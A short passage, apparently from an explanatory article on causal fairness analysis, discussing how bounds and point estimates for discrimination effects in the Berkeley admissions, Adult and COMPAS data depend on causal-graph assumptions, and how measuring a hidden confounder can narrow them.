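| Test of the Berkeley data | Between department and admission | A rejection of fairness, or no verdict | No verdict, with a range of 156 points for the direct effect in department C |

A narrow answer can still be unreliable. The two most precise results in the table, the direct effect in Adult and the spurious effect of race in COMPAS, depend heavily on where the researchers drew the arrows in their causal graphs. The Berkeley range is almost useless for deciding whether department C discriminated, but it assumes much less. An analyst can report the single figure alongside the range that remains when she drops the assumption she trusts least.

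Measuring the hidden cause can help more than any of these methods. In the earlier invented admissions example, where mathematical preparation affected both department and admission, the effect of being a woman in department 1 is only known to lie between −56 and +44 points. An analyst with a record of each applicant's preparation could find the correct value, −12, by comparing equally prepared men and women in the department.
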